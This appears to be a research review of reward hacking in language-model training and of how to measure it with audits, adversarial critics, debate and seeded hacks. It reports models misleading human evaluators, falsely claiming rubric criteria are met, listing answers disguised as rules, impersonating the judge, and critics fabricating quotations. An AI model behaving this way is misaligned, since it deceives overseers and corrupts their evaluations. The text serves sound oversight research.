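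Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the training reward caused most of the drop in sensitivity, and that the effect of further training depends on the reward.

### The critique of the training set-up

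Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that errors in the training set-up could explain much of this result. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the training for question answering, their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

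The code had two problems. First, it gave the language model only the first few hundred tokens of each story, though the stories average around 5,000. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o answered no for about 86% to 88% of the examples. Second, the code gave the reward model the question, the two possible answers and the argument for one of them, but none of the story.

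In most cases, the language model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, but training could still make the arguments more convincing. A developer would normally try to avoid this situation, so Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows what ordinary RLHF does.

They repeated the training with the general reward model after giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. The training curve in their appendix rises from 36% to 70% instead. The reward rose along with accuracy, so they found no sign of reward hacking.

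Another run makes the cause less clear. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the other changes but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the hacking. Their definition is also stricter than the original finding, in which approval rose while correctness hardly changed.

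Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because people working under time pressure cannot check every answer against a long text. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, but accept that others might disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of this.

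The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the language model. Labellers often judge answers without reading the sources, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would learn to do the same. The language model's setup is much less realistic, because the model is asked questions about a story without being shown the part that contains the answer.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward or the training on programs. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

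The critique does not invalidate the human measurements. The evaluators could see the whole passage, and they missed more of the wrong answers after training, whatever had caused the model to write them that way. So the study shows that training against a flawed reward can greatly reduce real evaluators' sensitivity. It does not show that RLHF usually does so when both models have the information they need, and the increases of 18 to 24 points are probably too large to expect in a well-designed system. An evaluator who wants to reuse an old sensitivity figure still needs some evidence that training has not changed it.

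### What happens to automatic judges during training

Language-model judges are cheap enough for researchers to track their errors throughout training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and three stronger models from different companies checked the judge's decisions.

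Before training, the weaker of two judges wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3% of its medical decisions and 19.8% of its science decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria all three checkers rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. It covers only new credits, so it is not comparable with the initial error rates, but the rise within each run shows that the judge became less reliable as the model adapted to it.

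With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. Better judges can therefore make sensitivity more stable. The types of error hardly changed during training for either judge. One common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. The model could produce more of the hacks that the judge already missed, so it did not need to discover new kinds.

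A more careful judge does not help if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Human labellers could fill in a similar checklist without mistakes and still approve worse answers.

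*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a simpler way to get a high score from a judge. During training, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the explanation the question asked for. The judge gave these answers an average score of 0.83, which fell to 0.42 when it regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims.

#### When the hacking starts

Researchers usually don't know when a model began to exploit a judge. To solve this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a known weakness into the judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They tested four features on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to exploit the bonus,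 and its total score kept rising while the ordinary score fell or levelled off.

The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier if the feature had already appeared more often in good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good work. A check of all eight models at step 50 would have found no hacking. In the other two cases, the models never learned to exploit the bonus, so a known weakness in a judge does not prove that a model is exploiting it.

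A second judge may miss the damage. One model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a language model, it scored higher than the other model, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for the same features.

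#### Changing only the checker

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models with different checkers to isolate the effect of a blind spot. The task was to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. The first checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so it accepted lists. The second checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a list failed but a real rule still worked.

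The model trained with the first checker began using lists partway through training and used them more and more, while the model trained with the second checker almost never did. This is good evidence that the blind spot caused the hacking, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle. GPT-5-mini, a model already in use, used no such shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest. Across all the models tested, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles and 40 from the easier half. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, which would make it harder for a person to spot.

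### Measuring sensitivity again

Evaluators have to compare labels on the model's latest outputs with a more reliable standard to find out how much labellers' sensitivity has changed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger judge every 20 steps, notes that a constant bias in either judge cannot widen the gap between their scores. An imperfect standard can therefore reveal that a model has started to exploit the training judge.

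A gold judge will not reveal reward hacking if training produces outputs that exploit both it and the training judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which models exploited simple judges of every size. When trained against judges that reason before giving a score, the models learned to fool the gold judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. The rising gold score in that experiment therefore partly reflected reward hacking. The unit tests that Wen and colleagues used as gold labels for programs were safer in this respect, because a wrong program cannot pass them by being persuasive.

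Developers can also collect new human labels on the trained model's outputs and train again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The opening example shows one reason why. If a second round removes another 90% of the hacks that labellers can catch, 0.8 of those hacks remain per 1,000 outputs, along with the 20 that labellers miss. The labelled hacking rate falls tenfold again, to 0.08%, but the true rate falls only from 2.8% to about 2.1%, and labellers now miss 96% of all hacks.

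## Auditing a held-out sample with experts or independent checks

A held-out audit applies a stronger check to a random sample of outputs, and developers never use its verdicts in training. An audit of 300 of the outputs that labellers approved in the last example would probably have found about six hacks.

The stronger check may be a review by an expert with no time limit, a set of tests the model has never seen, or a review by someone with evidence the labellers lacked. Access to evidence can matter more than skill, as with the invented figures attributed to a paywalled report.

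### Estimating how many hacks labellers missed

Ordinary labellers judge every output, and the stronger judge then examines a random sample of the outputs they approved. Suppose labellers judge 10,000 outputs, flag 100 that a further check confirms as hacks, and approve the other 9,900. Experts audit 300 of the approved outputs and find six hacks, or 2%. If the same rate holds across all the approved outputs, the labellers missed about 198 hacks, which brings the estimated total to 298, or about 3.0% of outputs.

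In general, if C of N outputs are confirmed hacks, labellers approved A outputs, and experts find k hacks among the n they audit, the estimated true hacking rate is

(C + A × k/n) / N.

The experts found only six hacks, so chance strongly affects the estimate. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.3% for the approved outputs, which makes the range for all outputs roughly 1.9% to 5.2%. If the experts had audited 1,200 outputs and found 24 hacks, the estimate would be the same, but the range for all outputs would narrow to 2.3% to 3.9%.

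The audit also provides an estimate of the labellers' sensitivity. They caught 100 of an estimated 298 hacks, or about 34%. This estimate is based on the hacks the model currently produces, so it doesn't rely on an earlier estimate of sensitivity, which training may have changed.

If the experts found no hacks among the 300, up to about 1% of the approved outputs could still be hacks. Adding the 1% that labellers caught, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. To lower the limit on missed hacks to 0.1% of approved outputs, experts would have to audit almost 3,000 of them and find no hacks.

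*SynthAVE* (2026) uses a similar calculation to check labels that language models produced for e-commerce data. An automatic validation step agreed with 88.9% of the labels, and an expert reviewed the rest. Audits of the agreed labels found no errors in the unanimous cases but overturned 12 of 300 mixed cases. Weighting each group by its size gave an error rate of 2.1% for the final labels, with an interval from 1.0% to 3.3%. The calculation assumes that the expert was always right. *SynthAVE* calls this the main limitation of its method, because it relied on one expert and could not measure how often experts disagree.

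### Choosing what to audit

The sample has to include approved outputs because the missed hacks are among them. If the experts had rechecked only the 100 flagged outputs, they would have confirmed 100 hacks and learned nothing about the other 198.

The audited sample also has to be random, since outputs chosen because they look suspicious don't show how common hacks are. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that images on which models fail are more likely to have wrong labels, so auditing only those images overstates the error rate of the whole set. For the same reason, *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) warns against estimating error rates from its audit of 240 emotion labels, 180 of which were chosen because they looked doubtful.

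Auditors can still concentrate on suspicious outputs if they know each output's chance of selection. Suppose a screening program marks 900 of the 9,900 approved outputs as suspicious. The experts audit 150 of these and 150 of the other 9,000, or one in six and one in 60. Each hack in the first group then counts as six, and each hack in the second counts as 60. If they find five in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 30 + 60 = 90 missed hacks. Treating all 300 as an ordinary random sample would give 198. The weighted estimate is unbiased, but it is very uncertain because two-thirds of it comes from a single hack. It also does not cover approved outputs that had no chance of selection.

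Developers should keep the experts' verdicts out of training because a model trained on them would learn to avoid the hacks that experts notice. Suppose the experts would recognise 150 of the 200 hacks that labellers miss. Once training has removed those 150, the next audit will find nothing, although at least 50 hacks remain. Setting aside some of the verdicts and training on the rest doesn't solve the problem, because the model can learn the experts' habits from the training verdicts, and the same habits affect the ones set aside. Using audit results to choose among many versions of a model has a similar but milder effect, because it favours versions whose hacks the experts miss.

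### Using audits to reduce hacking

Some audits are used in training to make hacks rarer, not to count them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, proves limits on what verdicts can guarantee, then presents a method that adds audits. In their theory, an audit reveals whether one accepted answer is correct. If a verifier has accepted ten answers, each could be correct or a hack, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. One audit rules out the half that disagree with its result, leaving 512. Without further assumptions, it takes all ten audits to leave a single combination.

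At each training step, their method adds a correction that makes the hacks found by audits less likely. The same parameters produce hacks and correct answers, so a simple correction could make correct answers less likely too. To prevent this, Moya and colleagues remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must then go to correct answers.

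Theorem 5.1 states when this works. Its coverage condition is that, throughout training, the model has zero probability of producing a hack outside the audited set. If the correction also outweighs the verifier's pressure towards hacks, the probability of a hack falls and the probability of a correct answer rises. With one more condition on the strength of the correction, the theorem limits q(t), the share of accepted answers that are hacks at time t:

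q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the size of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on hacks, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacks. The first term shrinks as training continues, while the second approaches D/(4λκ). If this limit is 0.1, hacks could still make up 10% of accepted answers after long training. Doubling λ would reduce this to 5% if D and κ stayed the same.

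The coverage condition is very demanding. To know that it holds, developers would need to know every hack the model might produce, including the main problem, hacks that nobody has discovered. But Moya and colleagues point out that partial coverage can be enough when making the audited hacks rarer also makes the others rarer.

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each request included a hint in which the last pair was right and the rest was wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. After preliminary training that included examples of copying, the model went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning in each run. The results are averages over five runs.

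| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| All audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

The model was nearly always wrong with no audits and nearly always right with a quarter audited, although the acceptance rates were almost identical. The better result took an average of only 72 audits per run. A simpler correction that did not protect the acceptance rate reached 96.1% correctness with a quarter audited, so protecting the acceptance rate did not improve the final result, but it did help the model reach high correctness sooner.

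This was a favourable case for partial auditing. The hint gave the model one obvious way to cheat, so what it learned from one audited hack probably applied to most of the others. The audits were also random in every round, so any accepted answer could be audited. In simulations with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues instead fixed the set of audited answers in advance, and hacks remained common when that set included few of them.

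The method also assumes that the audits are correct. In the experiment, a program compared all 12 digits with the right answer, and the proofs do not cover audits with systematic errors. An auditor who checked only the last pair, as the verifier did, would have marked every copied hint correct. The correction would then have been zero, and training would have gone the same way as with no audits.

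### When the experts are wrong

An expert's verdict depends on whether the expert can tell a hack from a good output, so the argument about labellers also applies to experts. In the two-stage example, six hacks among 300 outputs led to an estimate of 3.0%. If the experts recognise only half of the hacks that labellers miss, the estimate should be about 5.0%. If neither group can recognise some hacks, an audit by these experts cannot set an upper limit on the rate of those hacks, however large the audit is.

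Experts can also mistake honest outputs for hacks. If they wrongly flag 1% of honest outputs, about three of the six hacks they found are probably not hacks, and the estimate falls to 2.0%. Errors on this scale are realistic. *LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for generating images from several reference pictures, had human reviewers label 46,700 checklist items, with experts settling disagreements. A random audit of 5,604 final labels still led to corrections in 3.34% of them, which is higher than the 2% rate of hacks the experts in the example were trying to measure.

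#### Maintainers overturn test results

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in which automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these tests with the judgement of the software's maintainers. A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

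The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Their approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Because not all of them were reward hacks, an audit of hacking would have to count the reasons for rejection separately.

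To measure how consistently the maintainers judged changes, METR also gave them 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68%, so they disagreed with an earlier expert decision about a third of the time. METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This adjustment is a reasonable way to account for strict or erratic reviewing, but it can't reveal faults that every maintainer would miss.

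METR counted changes that failed the tests as failures. It checked this assumption on a small scale, and maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems.

#### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked for wrongly rejected work where it was most likely to occur, by auditing 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

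In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For one problem, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features the description left out. An evaluator who used these tests as the stronger check in an audit, and counted every failure as a hack, would have labeled some legitimate solutions as hacks. Human review found a few such solutions among the failures on EvilGenie's hidden tests.

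Faulty tests can also favour models that have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter that its description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI had already asked three experts to check each of 1,699 problems independently in 2024. It removed the problems in which they found faults and selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. At least 82 of those 500 (16.4%) were still faulty. The true number could be much larger, because OpenAI did not choose the 138 audited problems at random. If every unaudited problem were also faulty, the share would be 88.8%.

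OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reported serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and noted that such flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago. Stronger checks can therefore reveal errors that earlier experts missed, and a later check might reveal more.

#### Measuring the auditor

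Controls with known answers can measure some of an auditor's errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a person checked image labels without knowing which were controls, and the researchers used the controls to correct the results for that person's mistakes. Only 14 usable controls had wrong labels, so even an auditor who caught 12 of them could have a sensitivity anywhere from about 60% to 96%. The controls also have to resemble the errors in the real sample, and researchers can't make controls for a kind of error they have never thought of.

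### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Mathematical proof is a partial exception to this. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the kernel as the only part that gives mathematical certainty. The kernel will reject an invalid proof even if it would fool experts. Proofs about software can also cover every possible input, including those that nobody tested.

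The kernel can accept a proof of a statement that doesn't capture what anyone wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list is useless, but it has a valid proof, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

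Other mismatches are harder to notice. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A specification might require a bank balance after a withdrawal to equal the old balance minus the amount withdrawn. If balances are natural numbers, a program could let a customer with £3 withdraw £5, set the balance to zero, and satisfy the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists this behaviour among several common sources of error. In its audit, AI agents examined 161 reference specifications for verified programs and flagged 80 at least once as having bugs, 21 of which were based on a misinterpretation of the problem.

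*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal versions of mathematics problems that were easier than the originals because they omitted part of the problem or added a helpful assumption, such as limiting a problem about all real numbers to non-negative ones. A model that proved the easier version got full credit.

Expert review does not reliably catch errors in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean, reviewed the translations by hand, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra look for mistakes. The models found errors in the translations for 11 papers, which the researchers checked and fixed. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes similar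 cases in which the source text was clearly not what its author intended, so even a perfect translation would be wrong. Contributors to the public collection of the same name had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations by 2 October 2026, when it contained 3,604 statements.

Formal proof still greatly reduces the auditor's work. Once experts have checked a statement, the kernel can check any number of proofs of it. Experts could spend a week on one specification, but not on each of 10,000 outputs. The remaining risk is that they misread the specification.

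The method only works for tasks with a goal that someone can state formally, which excludes most advice and summaries. It can also reject good work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which requires formal proofs of open mathematical problems, notes that a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The alternative is to write a separate checking program for each problem, but these programs also make errors. In July 2026, another benchmark removed two problems because their checking programs could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

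### Waiting for real-world outcomes

Evaluators can also wait for later outcomes, which can expose a hack that both labellers and experts missed. In the build-cache case, the other team would discover that its file was missing the next time it needed the file, even if nobody had read the agent's work or suspected anything.

Outcomes can also be worse than a good test score suggests. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR finds the slowdown slightly less surprising now that maintainers have rejected many changes that passed the tests.

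In mathematics, the relevant outcome is whether a result survives scrutiny. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems that papers claim to have resolved with the help of AI. It treats them as claims, not as a final count of solved problems, because experts may later find errors or earlier work that already contained the result. By 2 October 2026, one AI system had proved 40 of the 50 formal statements from the *Annals*, and nobody had found another mistake in the statements since their release. People trying to prove a statement that was false by mistake might well have discovered the problem, but they would have proved one that was too easy by mistake without necessarily noticing.

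The lack of later complaints is weak evidence if nobody was looking for problems. Evaluators will find more hacks if they follow up a random sample for a fixed period than if they wait for reports, as with side effects in medical trials. They also need to know what share of hacks would come to light in that period. Suppose 40% of hacks cause a visible problem within six months, and a follow-up of 300 approved outputs finds none. The upper limit on missed hacks is then about 2.5% of approved outputs, compared with 1% for an audit that catches every hack. By the end of the six months, the developers may have released a new model that hacks in different ways.

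Some hacks never cause a visible problem. If a reader believes an invented figure and never checks it, six months of follow-up won't reveal the error.

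## Relabelling approved outputs with reviewers rewarded for finding faults

In adversarial relabelling, people or models re-examine outputs that labellers approved, and are rewarded only for proving that an approval was wrong. This gives them a reason to look up an invented figure that a labeller believed and so had no reason to check.

Reviewers rewarded for finding faults have much more reason to search than people giving an ordinary second opinion. A second labeller with the same ten minutes and the same fee will probably run the same simple tests as the first and approve the same programs. An adversarial reviewer examines only outputs that labellers have approved, and earns the bonus only by demonstrating a specific fault in a form that the first labeller can check.

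Developers can also fine reviewers for reports that fail this check. Suppose a proven fault earns $10 and a failed report costs $5. If p is the probability that a report will pass, reporting is profitable on average when 10p > 5(1 − p), that is, when p is above one third. Without the fine, reviewers would profit from reporting every suspicion, however weak.

Each hack that reviewers prove raises the lower bound on the true hacking rate. If adversarial reviewers proved 120 of the estimated 198 missed hacks in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the lower bound would rise from 1.0% to 2.2%. But the reviewers' count alone would not show how many hacks were left.

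### Hacks that are hard to find but easy to confirm

The method works best when confirming a fault takes much less effort than finding it. Students in Wen and colleagues' study approved some faulty programs. A reviewer might spend two hours on one of these before finding a large integer that makes it fail, but the student can then run the program on that integer and see the wrong answer within seconds. In the build-cache case, a reviewer could search the access records and show the labeller that another team had opened the deleted file that morning.

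Some real faults are harder to demonstrate. If nobody can access the paywalled report, a reviewer may be almost certain that the 62% is invented but unable to prove it. A fault in a large program may depend on how dozens of lines in different files interact, and the labeller may be unable to follow the explanation. Camera tampering that exploits unknown physics is an extreme case, because the labeller would have to learn the physics first.

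A true report of this kind looks much like a made-up one to the labeller. A reviewer who thinks the labeller will reject it expects to lose money by submitting it, so the fine that discourages guesses also discourages some correct reports.

### Critiques written by language models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether models could help people find faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained language models to criticise short summaries, each of which covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. People had written some of the summaries to mislead, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other labellers then listed every fault they could find, either alone or with eight critiques from a model to refer to.

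Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them, each give or take about 5 points. Even with the critiques, they missed more than half of the planted flaws. In model-written summaries, labellers found something to criticise 54% of the time without the critiques and 78% of the time with them.

Labellers might have been accepting bad critiques, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from labellers with help and 73% from those without, so accuracy was about the same. With help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

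In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) came closer to adversarial relabelling by looking for faults in work that people had already approved. They trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code, then ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training data that one labeller had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second labeller gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

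The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic objected to, while the 6% is a share of all the answers in the separate test, so the figures don't show that the critic found four times as many faults. If the critic objected to a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share as an ordinary second opinion found. The critic's advantage would then be that people had to reread only a quarter of the answers. Some of the 24% could also be false alarms, since the reviewers made their decisions after reading the critic's argument. Still, the result suggests that labellers approve many answers whose faults they would accept if someone pointed them out.

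### Training a critic against the model

In both of those experiments, critics examined finished work. In debate, developers train the critic together with the model it criticises, so the critic can adapt as the model learns new ways to win approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. One model wrote solutions as the solver and argued against them as the critic. The judge was a weaker language model that stayed fixed during training.

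The judge read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution. A model trained directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider this gain less important than what happened later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.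 The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the impersonation did not become common, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed up. This matters because developers who lack the correct answers could not tell when to stop training. Slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions. But it would not obviously explain the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse.

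The judge was a language model, so these results do not show how well people would judge the same arguments. It could also solve many of the problems itself, an advantage that human labellers often lack. When the researchers tested it as a solver, it got about 66% of them right.

Another experiment tested whether a critic that can recognise a fault can also demonstrate it. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it became accurate. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2022, when their models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed without producing a critique that explained the flaw. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Adversarial relabelling can therefore leave a hack approved even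 if the reviewer has detected it.

### Invented faults

Rewarding people or models for finding faults also gives them a reason to invent some. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only serious flaws. Early in training, it often accepted a solution as correct, but later it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Instructing it instead to argue as strongly as possible against every solution led to the same behaviour. The critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also raised minor objections to the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

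The critic became much less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost up to the level that the stronger judge had achieved without replies.

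In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

McAleese and colleagues found a similar trade-off in critiques of code. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also reported more bugs that were trivial or didn't exist. Models invented bugs more often than people did. People working with a model's suggestions fell in between, partly because they deleted some of them.

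Suppose labellers have approved 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are hacks. Reviewers report 16 of the hacks, but also report invented faults in 10% of the 980 honest outputs. The labellers then have to check 114 reports to confirm 16 hacks, which takes 19 hours at ten minutes each. If they also accept a fifth of the 98 invented faults, they will count about 36 hacks when there are only 20.

Requiring reviewers to demonstrate faults matters most here. If every report about a program includes an input that the labeller can run, very few invented faults will pass, and the main harm from false reports is the time it takes to reject them. If a report is an argument, as in debate, the labeller has to be good at judging arguments.

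### Seeded hacks

Developers can estimate reviewers' sensitivity, the share of hacks they find, by placing known hacks among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers report. Suppose developers add 50 hacks without telling the reviewers which outputs they are, and the reviewers catch 40. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. If the reviewers also find 16 hacks that the developers didn't plant, the estimated total of natural hacks is 16 / 0.8 = 20. An evaluator can also use the sensitivity to calculate an upper bound on the hacking rate.

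Seeded hacks, like the controls used to test auditors, have to resemble natural ones, and they cannot include a kind that nobody has thought of. Developers can make the seeds subtle without making them representative of natural hacks.

Seeded faults can also be too hard to find. When McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, they asked the contractors to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than natural bugs that labellers had already reported. But the natural bugs were a biased sample, because a person had noticed every one of them. Natural bugs that nobody had noticed could have been harder to find than the inserted ones.

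The critic's advantage over people also depended on the kind of bug. People preferred a model's critique to a human one more than 80% of the time when the code contained inserted bugs, but 63% of the time when it contained natural ones. Most of the critic's training had used inserted bugs. These figures measure preference rather than detection, but the gap is a reason to be careful about applying results from inserted faults to natural ones.

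#### Planted and natural hacks in recent benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well language models detect reward hacking in records of an agent's work. The three described here show how much the choice of hacks can matter, though none cleanly compares planted hacks with natural ones.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 programming records. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all of them, following a list of 54 kinds of hack, and 249 contain no hack. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The 63% is a macro F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms into one number, so it cannot serve as an estimate of sensitivity. The paper incorrectly describes it as the share of hacks detected.

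All the hacks in TRACE are planted. Three software engineers reviewed the records, and Deshpande and colleagues removed the roughly 19% that the engineers rejected. A hack that none of the engineers could see would probably have been removed too. The benchmark can show that a model misses hacks that people recognise, but it provides little evidence about hacks that people and models both miss.

In October, Li, Jin and colleagues released HackBench in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). It has 41 records of AI research agents with natural hacks and 128 with planted ones. The researchers had hoped to use more natural hacks, but agents told not to cheat seldom did, and when they did, they used only a few methods. So the researchers had a language model insert other kinds of hack into honest records and edit the later output to match. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of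 a hack, and the detector has to identify that command.

On average, the best detector, Claude Opus 5, found 72.6% of the hacking commands in each record, and 69.7% of the commands it flagged were hacks. These averages combine natural and planted hacks, so they do not show which kind was easier to find. Every record contains a hack, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a detector would wrongly flag a record without one.

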